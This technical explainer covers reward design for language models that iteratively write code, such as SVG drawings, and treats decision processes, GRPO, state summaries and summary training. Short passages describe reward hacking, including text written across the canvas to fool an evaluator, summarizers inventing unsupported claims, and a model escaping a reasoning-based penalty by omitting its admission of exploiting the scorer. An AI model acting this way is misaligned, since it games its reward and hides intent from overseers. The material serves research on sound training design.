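# Reward functions for language models that write code in a loop

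## A model that writes code in a loop, described as a decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions instead of from examples of correct answers. AI developers use it to train large language models to solve mathematical problems, repair software and draw pictures by writing code. In much of this work, the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the model reads a record of the result before writing the next version. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each attempt or to the whole series of attempts. Training then changes the model so that attempts with high numbers become more likely.

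Code suits this kind of training because a compiler or a set of tests can check it automatically. But the reward is a single number that has to reflect several aims. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, that a program can compile and still fail its tests, or behave correctly and still be slow or hard to read. Drawings add another problem because no test can determine whether a picture is good.

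### The lighthouse

Suppose a user asks a language model for a picture of a lighthouse. The model writes SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that describes a picture as shapes, coordinates and colours. A renderer turns the code into an image, and an evaluator gives the image a score between 0 and 1. The evaluator may be a program, another model or a person. The model has four turns, and before each one it receives a short structured record, the state summary, in place of the full history. The summary holds:

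- the brief, meaning the user's request
- the current program
- the last score
- the best score so far
- notes on what to fix
- the number of turns left

The four pictures score 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.70. The third attempt makes the picture worse, so at the start of the fourth turn the summary shows a last score of 0.40, a best score of 0.50 and one turn left.

Existing systems work much like this. *RefineSVG* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to copy a target image into SVG in two passes. The model writes a first draft, the system renders it and returns a heat map of its differences from the target, and the model writes a correction. In *GVR-Coder* (2026), a verifying model returns a pass-or-fail decision, written feedback and a score, and a repairing model uses the written feedback to revise the current SVG program.

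### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical description of such a loop is the Markov decision process. The index $t = 1, 2, 3, 4$ numbers the steps (or turns). The state $s_t$ is everything about the situation before step $t$ that affects what happens next and what the evaluator rewards. The action $a_t$ is the program the model writes. The transition $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state; in the lighthouse loop it covers rendering the code, scoring the image and updating the summary. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible program a probability in each state. Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the number the evaluator assigns to the step. Many textbooks write $r_{t+1}$ for the same quantity.

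"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend on the past only through the present state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include every part of the past that affects the future. A state summary may omit relevant information, such as an earlier draft or a setting inside the evaluator. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, therefore models multi-turn work as a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, the policy chooses actions based on its observations and its record of them, without access to the full state.

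The aim of training is a high return, which is the sum of rewards from a step onward, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If each picture's score is the reward for its step, the lighthouse run has a return of 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.80 with $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is about 1.48, because later scores are discounted more, and the last picture's 0.70 counts as 0.51. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) notes that language-model applications commonly set $\gamma$ to 1. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the average return the policy gets from that state onward.

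### One loop, three sizes of action

An action in a decision process can be any size. The textbook's examples range from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school. In the lighthouse loop, a designer can treat each token (the word fragment or symbol that a language model produces at each step), each whole program or the whole run as one action, and the reward function changes with that choice.

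| Action | Decisions in the lighthouse run | What the policy has before it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token | about 8,000 | the text so far | zero for almost every token; the score falls on the last token of a program or of the run |
| A program | 4 | the state summary | 0.20, 0.50, 0.40, 0.70 |
| A run | 1 | the brief | one number for all four turns, such as 0.70 |

The figure of 8,000 assumes about 2,000 tokens per program, close to the average that Liu and colleagues measured over 1.55 million SVG files before they shortened the encoding.

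Within one program, the token-level transition is trivial, since each new token is added to the end of the text. The reward is harder to define, because nobody can say what a single bracket or coordinate is worth. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, write the usual solution as a function that equals the score when the text ends and zero everywhere else. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) extends this to many turns by indexing each token by its turn and its place within the turn, and gives a reward only to the final token of the whole run.

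If each action is a whole program, the process has one step per turn of the loop, and each step produces something the evaluator can score. With only one turn, the process is what *SeeUPO* (2026) describes as a contextual bandit, in which the policy makes one choice in a given situation and receives a reward, and the choice affects nothing later. The model in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) is an example, since it writes one SVG program per request and gets a reward computed from the rendered image. The lighthouse loop is different because the program from turn 2 is the starting point for turn 3.

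The coarsest division treats all the turns together. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with language models that play small games and shop on a simulated website, training them on the total reward of each run. He and colleagues proved that even if the true rewards belong to individual tokens, rewards for complete responses are enough to estimate the correct direction of training without bias (correctly on average over many samples), although the estimate from any single run can still be wrong. Their proof requires the response's reward to equal the (discounted) sum of the token rewards.

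### Advantage and GRPO

A score of 0.70 means little until the trainer knows what the model usually achieves. Training methods therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better an action scored than a baseline. Some methods train a second network to predict the value of each state and use the prediction as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, avoids the second network. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and the average score of the group is the baseline:

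$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model makes four separate attempts at the lighthouse brief, and each attempt's reward is its final score. The attempt described above scores 0.70, and the others score 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.158, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the first two attempts and lowers the probability of those in the other two, in proportion to the advantages.

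GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, so it reinforces the third program of the 0.70 run, which made the picture worse, as strongly as the fourth, which fixed it. Deciding how much each action contributed to a later result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as runs get longer. Zhang cites a software-repair set-up in which runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

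Dividing by $\sigma$ can amplify noise in the scores, which matters when choosing an evaluator. If the four runs had ended at 0.70, 0.69, 0.67 and 0.66, the advantages would be the same as before, although the gaps are ten times smaller and might be only noise. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in long searches for better programs. Late in a search, the candidates' scores differed by little more than the evaluator's noise, and GRPO turned those differences into large, unstable updates. A variant named Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which gives advantages of ±0.20 and ±0.10 for the original scores and ±0.02 and ±0.01 for the closer ones.

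The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score the same, called a silent group here. For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026) give the probability of a silent group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$ in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, where $p$ is the model's probability of success and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. If the model solves a task one time in twenty, a group of eight is silent about 66% of the time. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, they put the share of silent groups at 44% for groups of eight. Graded scores like those of the lighthouse seldom tie exactly, so they produce fewer silent groups.

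### Outcome and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. In the lighthouse run, it is 0 for the first three turns and 0.70 for the last. A process reward scores an intermediate step or part of a program, so in the same run the model receives 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.70 over the four turns. RefineSVG uses an outcome reward. Its evaluator scores only the corrected picture, so a poor draft gets the same reward as a good one if it leads to an equally good correction.

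*DeepSeekMath* defines GRPO for both outcome and process rewards. In the outcome version, each attempt gets one reward and all its tokens share one advantage. In the process version, a trained model scores every reasoning step, and the method normalizes these scores by the group's mean and standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward, so it gets no credit for earlier steps. The process version did better on two mathematics benchmarks. This is modest evidence that it would do better in code loops, because the model had only 1.3 billion parameters and its steps were lines of reasoning rather than executed programs.

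Process rewards can also change the goal. Four dull pictures that each score 0.46 have an undiscounted return of 1.84, which is higher than the lighthouse run's 1.80, although the user would much prefer the picture that scored 0.70. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a similar example from chess, in which a program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. One remedy is to reward differences in a potential, a number that measures how promising a state is.

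### Training the model and choosing a program

A score has two uses in such a loop. It can be used to train the model's weights, as in GRPO, or to decide which program to keep. For example, after the third picture scores 0.40, the loop can discard that program and give the model the second one, which scored 0.50, to revise. Selecting programs this way requires no training. AlphaEvolve, a program-search system from Google DeepMind, uses a frozen model and puts the best earlier programs into new prompts.

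*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) uses one score both to choose which programs to build on and to train the model. The method picks an earlier program from a store, favouring those with high scores. The model writes a new version, the evaluator scores it, and the new program goes into the store. The method then uses that score to update the model's weights. At the end, it returns the best program it has found. In one contest for programming graphics processors, it produced code that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, against 1,371 for the best human entry.

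Training and selection place different demands on a score. Ordinary training aims at a good average, but a search needs only one excellent program, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed their training objective to favour the highest scores. Picking the best program also depends only on the order of the scores, whereas training depends on their sizes too. Squaring the four final scores in the GRPO example would not change which program wins, but it would change the advantages to +1.35, +0.54, −0.72 and −1.16. A faulty score used for selection leaves the user with one bad program, but the harm lasts longer in training because the score changes what the model tends to write from then on.

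### What the designer has to settle

Masud and colleagues classify reward designs for software by the signal used, the level of detail at which it is given, and how several signals are combined. Designing a reward for a loop like the lighthouse's means answering three questions.

- What does the reward depend on? The evaluator could score the picture alone, compare it with a reference image that the model never receives, or measure the improvement over the previous turn. Each choice would give the fourth program a different number.
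- When does the evaluator compute it? A score after every turn gives the model early guidance. A score at the end stays closer to what the user wants, but leaves the credit for each turn unsettled.
- How can the model exploit it? Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that the designer would reject, such as writing the word "lighthouse" across the canvas for an evaluator that responds to text in images. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of rewards outside the agent, beyond its power to change at will. A policy whose actions are programs puts that condition under strain, because those programs may run on the same machine as the evaluator.

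## What the summary of the state must contain

The model's next program can depend only on what the state summary contains. The summary can omit much of the history without harm, provided that any two histories with the same summary lead to the same rewards and the same probabilities for what happens next, whatever the model writes.

### When a summary can stand in for the history

Let $h_t$ be the full history before step $t$, meaning every program, picture and score so far, and let $\phi(h_t)$ be its summary. The summary is sufficient if, for any two histories $h$ and $h'$ with $\phi(h) = \phi(h')$ and for every program $a$,

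$$P(r_t, \phi(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t = h, a_t = a) = P(r_t, \phi(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t = h', a_t = a)$$

A summary has the Markov property if, for any action, it gives the same joint probability of the reward and the next summary as the complete history would. According to *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020), the best policy that sees only such a summary does as well as the best policy that sees complete histories.

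In an exercise from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a force pushes an object along a line. The object's position and velocity together are a sufficient state, but position alone is not, because the next position also depends on velocity. Using the last two positions to get a rough velocity often works in practice, although the state is then only approximately sufficient.

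Sufficiency concerns only the future, so the summary doesn't have to contain enough to reconstruct the history. Sufficiency also depends on the reward function, so changing the reward may make a sufficient summary insufficient.

### Two histories that look alike

Suppose the reward for a turn is the improvement over the best score so far, or zero if the score doesn't improve on it. The summary contains the brief, the current program, the last score and the number of turns left, but not the best score. Two runs reach the fourth turn with the same third program.

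| Scores so far | Last score | Best score (not in the summary) | Reward for a new picture at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The evaluator computes the correct reward in both runs, but the policy receives identical summaries. Suppose the two histories are equally common and the model's next picture always scores 0.70. A baseline learned from the summary then settles at 0.25, so the same program gets an advantage of −0.05 in one run and +0.05 in the other because of a difference in history that the summary omits.

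The omission can also make it impossible to identify the best action. Suppose the model can make a safe edit that always scores 0.50, or redraw the picture, which scores 0.70 a quarter of the time and 0.10 otherwise. After the first history, the safe edit earns nothing and the redraw earns 0.05 on average. After the second, the safe edit earns 0.10 and the redraw averages 0.075. A policy that could tell the histories apart would redraw after the first and edit after the second, averaging 0.075. A policy given only the last score must treat both alike and can average at most 0.0625.

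Adding the best score to the summary fixes this. The two summaries now differ, and the loop can compute the reward from the new score and the stored best. It can also update the stored best without the earlier drafts, by keeping the larger score.

With $\gamma = 1$, the improvements in the original lighthouse run add up to its best score, 0.20 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.70, so the loop is maximizing the highest score it reaches. *To the Max* (2024) finds that, for objectives of this kind, the best action depends on the highest reward so far, so its method adds that maximum to the state. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the idea to other objectives that are not sums of rewards. Storing every past reward would always work, but the state would grow with the run. For the objectives in that paper, a small addition of constant size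 was enough.

The same reasoning gives the fields that common rewards need, beyond the brief and the current program.

| Reward | Field to add |
|---|---|
| Score of the new picture alone | none |
| Improvement over the last turn | last score |
| Improvement over the best so far | best score |
| Best score of the run, given at the end | best score, turns left |
| Average score of the run, given at the end | total of the scores, turns taken, turns left |
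| Bonus for each test passed for the first time | tests already passed |
| Penalty for repeating a failed program | a record of failed programs |
| Novelty compared with earlier pictures | descriptions of those pictures |

The summary needs some fields because they affect what happens next. For example, if the loop can return to its best program, the summary must include that program. Ordinary code can fill in most of these fields, which is safer than asking the model to remember a score. Free text is necessary only for things like notes on what to fix or summaries of earlier reasoning, such as those carried forward by Kevin, a model trained to write GPU code over several turns.

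Sometimes the designer does not know which field is missing. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet been served. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the reward looks arbitrary. The paper's algorithms learn a small state machine from records of past runs and add its current state to the robot's state, which makes the reward predictable.

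### How much a lossy summary can cost

A record made of fields can meet the condition exactly. Free text usually cannot, so the question becomes how much is lost. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Decide with Just Enough*, define approximate sufficiency by behaviour: the best policy given the summary should assign nearly the same probabilities to actions as the best policy given the full history. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, bound the loss in return instead. In their set-up, one model updates a summary after each new observation, and a second model with frozen weights acts on the summary and the latest observation. They prove that

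$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|V^*(H_t) - V^*(z_t)\big| \le \frac{R_{\max}\sqrt{2L}}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad L = \sup_k I(Y_k; H_k \mid z_k)$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $H_t$ is the full history and $z_t$ the summary, which has a fixed token limit.
- $V^*(H_t)$ is the best average return available to a policy that sees the full history, and $V^*(z_t)$ the best available from the summary.
- $Y_t$ is the target, meaning whatever about the task determines later rewards. For a model that reads a scientific paper and then faces questions on it, the target is the correct answers.
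- $I(Y_k; H_k \mid z_k)$ is the information lost at step $k$: how much the full history would reduce the uncertainty about the target for a reader who already has the summary. The symbol $\sup_k$ picks the worst step, so $L$ is the largest such loss.
- $R_{\max}$ is the largest size a reward can have, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the runs that the summarizer produces.

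The theorem assumes that rewards and future observations depend on the history only through the target and the chosen action, that the summarizer writes from the history without access to the target, and that the acting model chooses using only the summary and the latest observation. The proof compares the belief about the target given the history with the belief given the summary. It shows that errors in predicting rewards and observations grow at most in proportion to the difference between these beliefs, then adds up those errors over the remaining steps.

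The bound is very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the right-hand side is about 141 times $\sqrt{L}$. Values then lie between −10 and 10, so any two differ by at most 20, and the bound is below 20 only if the lost information is below 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits. Omitting the best score from the lighthouse summary loses one bit when the two histories are equally likely. The bound is then at least 118, while the average gap in the redrawing example is 0.025. At the common setting of $\gamma = 1$, the bound is infinite. The theorem is a good reason to train summaries to keep information about the target, but a designer cannot use it to estimate the damage from a particular omission.

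The same paper also shows that if each update loses at most $\varepsilon$ of the information about the target, then $t$ updates lose at most $t\varepsilon$. A detail left out of one summary is lost unless the model observes it again. Code loops are partly protected because the model can usually reread the current program.

### Why prediction alone invites invented content

The bound suggests rewarding the summarizer with the probability that a critic, a separate trained model, assigns to the true target after reading the summary. The target is available to the critic during training but never to the summarizer.

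The critic can predict the target equally well from many different texts. A short target uses up little of the token limit, and the summarizer can fill the rest with fluent text that has no basis in the history. In the lighthouse loop, the summarizer might write in its notes that someone complained about a missing beam of light when nobody had, because drawings of lighthouses often lack one. If the target includes a beam, the invented note even raises the reward.

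Jeong and colleagues therefore add a consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{cons},t} = \frac{1}{|z_t|}\sum_i \big[\log q(z_{t,i} \mid z_{t,<i}, \tilde{H}_t) - \log q(z_{t,i} \mid z_{t,<i}, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the critic's probability, $z_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th token of the summary, $\tilde{H}_t$ is the previous summary with the latest action and observation, and $\varnothing$ is a placeholder that contains none of that history. A token receives a positive reward when the recent history makes it more likely, so an unsupported claim receives about zero or less. The prediction reward has the same form. It subtracts how well the critic predicts the target without a summary, so easy targets don't inflate the score.

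The experiments covered two tasks. In one, the summarizer read papers 500 tokens at a time and kept a summary of at most 500 tokens, and the acting model then answered questions from the summary alone. It lost points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. In the other, the summarizer tracked a simulated user's wishes through a conversation. Another model checked the final summaries for claims that contradicted the source.

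| Rewards used in training | Score on questions about papers | Contradicted claims, papers | Contradicted claims, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final task reward only | 54.4% | 0.65% | 7.04% |
| Final and prediction | 51.5% | 0.56% | 6.48% |
| Prediction and consistency | 50.3% | 0.78% | 10.53% |
| All three | 66.4% | 1.06% | 4.27% |

On the dialogues, adding the consistency reward cut contradictions from 6.48% to 4.27%, which supports the argument about invented content. On the papers, contradictions were rare with or without the reward, and slightly more common with it. The question score on the papers probably rose because the summaries kept more useful detail, since those from the full method averaged 54.0 supported claims, against 49.9 for those trained without the consistency reward.

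### CompactionRL, step by step

Long coding tasks produce more text than fits in a model's context window, the amount it can read at once. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model both to do the work and to write the summaries that let it continue.

1. The model works with its full history in view until fewer than 10,240 tokens of room remain. The total budget is 64,000 or 80,000 tokens, depending on the model.
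2. A fixed instruction asks it for a summary. The required contents include the user's requests, the files it has examined or changed, errors and how it dealt with them, decisions, pending tasks and the current work.
3. The loop discards the old history. The model continues with the system instructions, the summary and the last two turns word for word.
4. This can happen up to three times. At the end, tests determine one reward for the whole run, and training applies it to the summaries as well as to the work.

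Assigning credit across the summaries takes some care. The method uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second network predicts the value of each point in the run. It trains on each stretch between summaries separately, and a simple implementation would place the final reward at the end of every stretch. A summary written long before the end would then appear to lead straight to success. Li and colleagues correct this by shrinking the advantages of earlier stretches:

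$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\,A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

$A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$ is the advantage of token $i$ computed within stretch $s$, $N_{>s}$ is the number of trained tokens after that stretch, and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly credit fades with distance. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9999 and 10,000 tokens follow, the factor is 0.37. The correction is approximate because an exact one would carry the value network's errors back from each stretch to the one before it. The method also gives every token equal weight in training, so having more summaries does not by itself give a run more weight.

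The summaries are also why CompactionRL uses PPO instead of GRPO. After a summary, attempts at the same task are no longer in comparable states, so their average reward is a poor baseline. SUPO, an earlier method by Lu and colleagues (2025), uses GRPO and gives every stretch of a run the same advantage. When Li and colleagues reimplemented SUPO, it scored 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests for the fix, while CompactionRL scored 66.4%.

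In one experiment, Li and colleagues kept the working model, GLM-4.7-Flash, unchanged and varied only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 49.0% with the weakest summarizer, 50.5% when GLM-4.7-Flash wrote its own summaries, and 55.5% with the best summarizer. All their tests on this benchmark use the same 200 tasks, so there was a difference of 13 tasks between the weakest and best summarizers. The effect is substantial, but the sample is small.

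The main results compare training methods, with summaries enabled in every test. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model carries out tasks by typing commands.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without summaries | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
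| With summaries, but not training the summary text | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Full CompactionRL | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

On SWE-bench, most of the gain came from training the model to continue from a summary, and training it to write the summaries added less than two points. On Terminal-Bench, scores hardly improved until the training also covered writing the summaries. Removing the credit correction from the larger model's training lowered its SWE-bench score by 3.4 points.

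### Whether a summary needs its own reward

CompactionRL has no separate reward for summary quality. Li and colleagues argue that a hand-designed measure may not reflect which details the model will need later. The final reward still improved the summaries somewhat. A judge model rated them 3.52 out of 5, against 3.30 for summaries from a model trained without summarizing. They also grew longer and more detailed during training. The weaker summaries contained wrong diagnoses of failed tests, out-of-date accounts of the code and premature claims that the work was done.

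The argument for rewarding summaries directly is that a final result gives little information about any one of them. In training, MaxIM's summarizer makes up to 20 updates before the answers are graded, and direct rewards raised its score from 54.4% to 66.4%. Jeong and colleagues got the best result by fading these rewards out around the middle of training. Keeping them at full strength throughout gave a score of only 57.1%.

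*SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards summaries without using the task result. It hides about half of an old history and has a frozen model reconstruct the hidden text from the summary and the visible half. A judge model scores how much of the hidden text the reconstruction recovers and how much of the reconstruction is true, and the reward subtracts a penalty for length. This is a stronger requirement than sufficiency, because it rewards details that no later decision will need. But the method requires no tests or correct answers, and the resulting summarizer works with several different agents.

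On SWE-bench Verified, an agent using SumOne's summaries solved 59% of tasks, compared with 63% with its full history and 56% when it summarized its own work. Using SumOne's summaries cost about a quarter as much as using the full history. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with a judge model's direct opinion of each summary as the reward, and the agent solved 54% of tasks with that version. So a model's opinion of whether a summary looks good is one of the weaker forms of direct reward.

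Another kind of reward scores each update of the memory. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, trained a model to answer questions from long collections of documents. At each step they measured how many words of the correct answer appeared in the memory, and rewarded the increase:

$$r_{\text{memory},t} = \max_{y \in Y}\text{recall}(m_t, y) - \max_{y \in Y}\text{recall}(m_{t-1}, y)$$

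Here $m_t$ is the memory after step $t$ and $Y$ is the set of acceptable answers, which is again privileged information. The training reward combined this step reward and two smaller ones with the reward for the final answer. With 6,400 documents, accuracy was 63.3% using the final reward alone. It rose to 66.1% with a weight of 0.2 on the step rewards, but fell to 52.0% with a weight of 0.8, which distracted the model from answering correctly.

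This method would be harder to use in a code loop. In the document task, every attempt reads the same passage at the same step, so comparing memories step by step is fair. In a code loop, each program changes what the model sees next, and the task seldom has a short correct answer to look for in the summary.

None of these experiments adds a summary reward to something like CompactionRL, which would compare the two approaches directly in a code loop. The number of summaries may explain part of the disagreement. With at most three per run, the final reward can probably train them adequately, but with 20 it is much harder to determine how much each one contributed. A loop as short as the lighthouse's, with most fields filled in by code, seems to have little need for a separate summary reward.

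### Losing track of the task after compression

A summary can contain the right facts without making clear what the model has already done. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications. The agent can look up earlier information again, so a forgotten fact is seldom lost.

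One test replayed the last decision of a run and sampled the agent's next action from different versions of the history. The agent stopped in 44.6% of samples with the most compressed summaries, 66.6% with the full history, and 77.2% with only the most recent messages. Summaries often led it to keep working on a task it had finished.

Min and colleagues also restarted agents from 590 points where a summary had replaced part of the history, and compared them with agents that still had the original text. The first action after a summary produced 0.108 more errors on average, and repeated actions became more common from the second action onward. These results come from one benchmark, and Min and colleagues call them preliminary. Their experiments cannot fully separate missing information from information the agent has but fails to use.

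Min and colleagues scored summaries by having the agent continue from the same situation twice, once with the original text and once with the summary. The summary's score falls with each additional blocked or repeated action. They used these scores to rewrite the instructions for summarizing, without training any model. Success on the test tasks rose from 71.4% with the best existing instructions to 77.1% with the rewritten ones, compared with 85.7% with no compression. This kind of score falls between the two sides of the dispute over rewards because it judges each summary separately, but by its effect on the work.

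The findings suggest recording completed steps and stopping conditions as explicit fields, and keeping the latest exchange word for word. Another safeguard is to keep the original history searchable. In *ACM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) contrast this with methods such as MEM1, by Zhou and colleagues (2025), which condenses a run into a compact memory at every turn. In ACM, the agent decides when to summarize and can search the messages it has removed. On SWE-bench Verified, two methods that forced a summary at a fixed threshold scored slightly below an agent with no memory management (47.5% and 48.0%, against 48.9%). ACM reached 50.8% without further training and 53.0% with it. An agent that can search the old messages can recover a detail the summary omits, provided that the summary contains enough for it to know that there is something to look up.

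## What information the reward depends on

The state summary limits what the policy can use, but it doesn't have to limit the evaluator. The evaluator can use less information than the policy, such as only the finished picture, or far more, such as every earlier draft and a reference picture that the policy never receives.

### Four forms of reward function

A reward can depend on the state alone, on the state and action, on those two plus the next state, or on the whole history. The examples below show each case for the lighthouse loop, where `s` is the state before the turn, `a` is the new program, `s_next` is the state after the turn, and `h` is the list of all attempts so far.

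```python
def from_state(s_next):
    return s_next.score

def from_state_and_action(s, a):
    return -0.2 if "<text" in a and not s.brief_asks_for_text else 0

def from_transition(s, a, s_next):
    return s_next.score - s.score

def from_history(h):
    earlier = [attempt.program for attempt in h[:-1]]
    return 0 if h[-1].program in earlier else h[-1].score
```

Suppose the first three pictures scored 0.20, 0.50 and 0.40. The four functions give these rewards for three possible fourth turns.

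| Reward depends on | New picture, scoring 0.70 | Second program again, scoring 0.50 | New picture with "lighthouse" written across it, scoring 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State alone | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| State and action | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| State, action and next state | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Whole history | 0.70 | 0 | 0.80 |

A reward that depends only on the state suits goals about the finished product, such as the share of tests that a code base passes. It doesn't depend on whether the model improved the program or started with a good one, or on how the model made its changes. Two edits that leave identical files earn the same reward, even if one was a single careful change and the other deleted the whole folder and rebuilt it.

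If the reward also depends on the action, the designer can penalize features of the program, such as a forbidden command or needless length, and the evaluator can apply the penalty before the program runs. But the reward still doesn't depend on the outcome. A program that downloads a file over an unreliable network gets the same reward whether the download succeeds or fails.

A reward that also depends on the next state can cover measured running time, improvement, or damage that really occurred. In theory this adds little, because the designer could replace such a reward with its average over the possible next states:

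$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s,a,s')$$

Every policy has the same expected return under both rewards. But to compute the average, the evaluator would have to know how likely each outcome is, and with code it is usually easier to run the program and observe the result. This form still can't take into account anything earlier that the state doesn't record. In the table, the model earns 0.10 for resubmitting its second program only because the third was worse.

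A reward that depends on the whole history can express anything computable from the record, including a ban on repeats. But the evaluator must store and read a record that grows with every turn. A policy that works from a summary may also be unable to predict its reward, as happened when the summary left out the best score.

### Tasks that no reward on states and actions can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some tasks, no reward on states and actions can capture what is wanted. They found such tasks, in particular environments, for each of three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of whole runs. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward for a finite environment or establish that none exists.

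A small drawing task shows how this can happen. A model draws a lighthouse in two turns, first the tower and then the sea, and uses either flat colour (F) or shading (S) for each. The user accepts both styles as long as the two parts match. The state records only which part comes next. Writing $V_{FS}$ for the return from a flat tower and a shaded sea, and so on, the returns are

$$V_{FF} = r(\text{tower},F) + r(\text{sea},F), \qquad V_{SS} = r(\text{tower},S) + r(\text{sea},S)$$

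$$V_{FS} = r(\text{tower},F) + r(\text{sea},S), \qquad V_{SF} = r(\text{tower},S) + r(\text{sea},F)$$

The same four rewards appear in both lines, so $V_{FF} + V_{SS} = V_{FS} + V_{SF}$ whatever numbers the designer chooses. The designer therefore can't make both matching pictures earn more than both mixed ones, since that would make the left side larger. Discounting the second turn doesn't change this, and neither does letting the reward depend on the next state, which is the same after either style.

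The designer can still make one matching policy the best, for example by rewarding only flat colour, but that penalizes a fully shaded picture, which the user would have accepted. It is better to record the tower's style in the state, so that the reward for the sea can depend on it. The impossibility therefore depends on how the state is described. A loop that keeps the whole current program in its summary avoids this example, but a loop that writes separate files and doesn't keep the earlier ones may not.

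### Program text, results and reasoning

Each turn can produce three kinds of evidence: the program's text, the results of running it, and the reasoning the model wrote first. The text shows the program's length, its structure and any forbidden commands. The results show whether the program works, at least on the inputs the evaluator tried. The reasoning may reveal why the model chose the program, including whether it intended to exploit the score.

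An evaluator that uses more than the results can give different rewards for identical behaviour. Two SVG programs may draw exactly the same pixels, one with 400 hand-placed coordinates and the other with 12 simple shapes. An evaluator that also rewards short code would give the second a higher score. This difference may be deliberate, since a person who has to edit the file would prefer the second too.

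Reasoning is a harder case. Let $z$ be the reasoning before program $a$. If the loop discards the reasoning after the turn, then

$$P(s' \mid s, z, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)$$

so the reasoning has no effect on what happens once the program is fixed. An evaluator that reads $z$ can nevertheless penalize one of two identical programs because the model admitted that it was exploiting the scorer. The model can avoid the penalty by changing the program or by leaving out the admission.

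### Privileged information and SWEET-RL

Identical programs can also earn different rewards when the evaluator uses privileged information, such as a reference solution, that the policy never sees. This information is available during training because the designer prepared the task. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to judge individual turns. The reward is $r(o_t, a_t, c)$, where $o_t$ is the interaction so far, $a_t$ is the response the policy chooses from $o_t$ alone, and $c$ is the hidden information, which stays fixed throughout the run.

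Their benchmark, ColBench, has two tasks in which a model works with a simulated person for up to 10 rounds.

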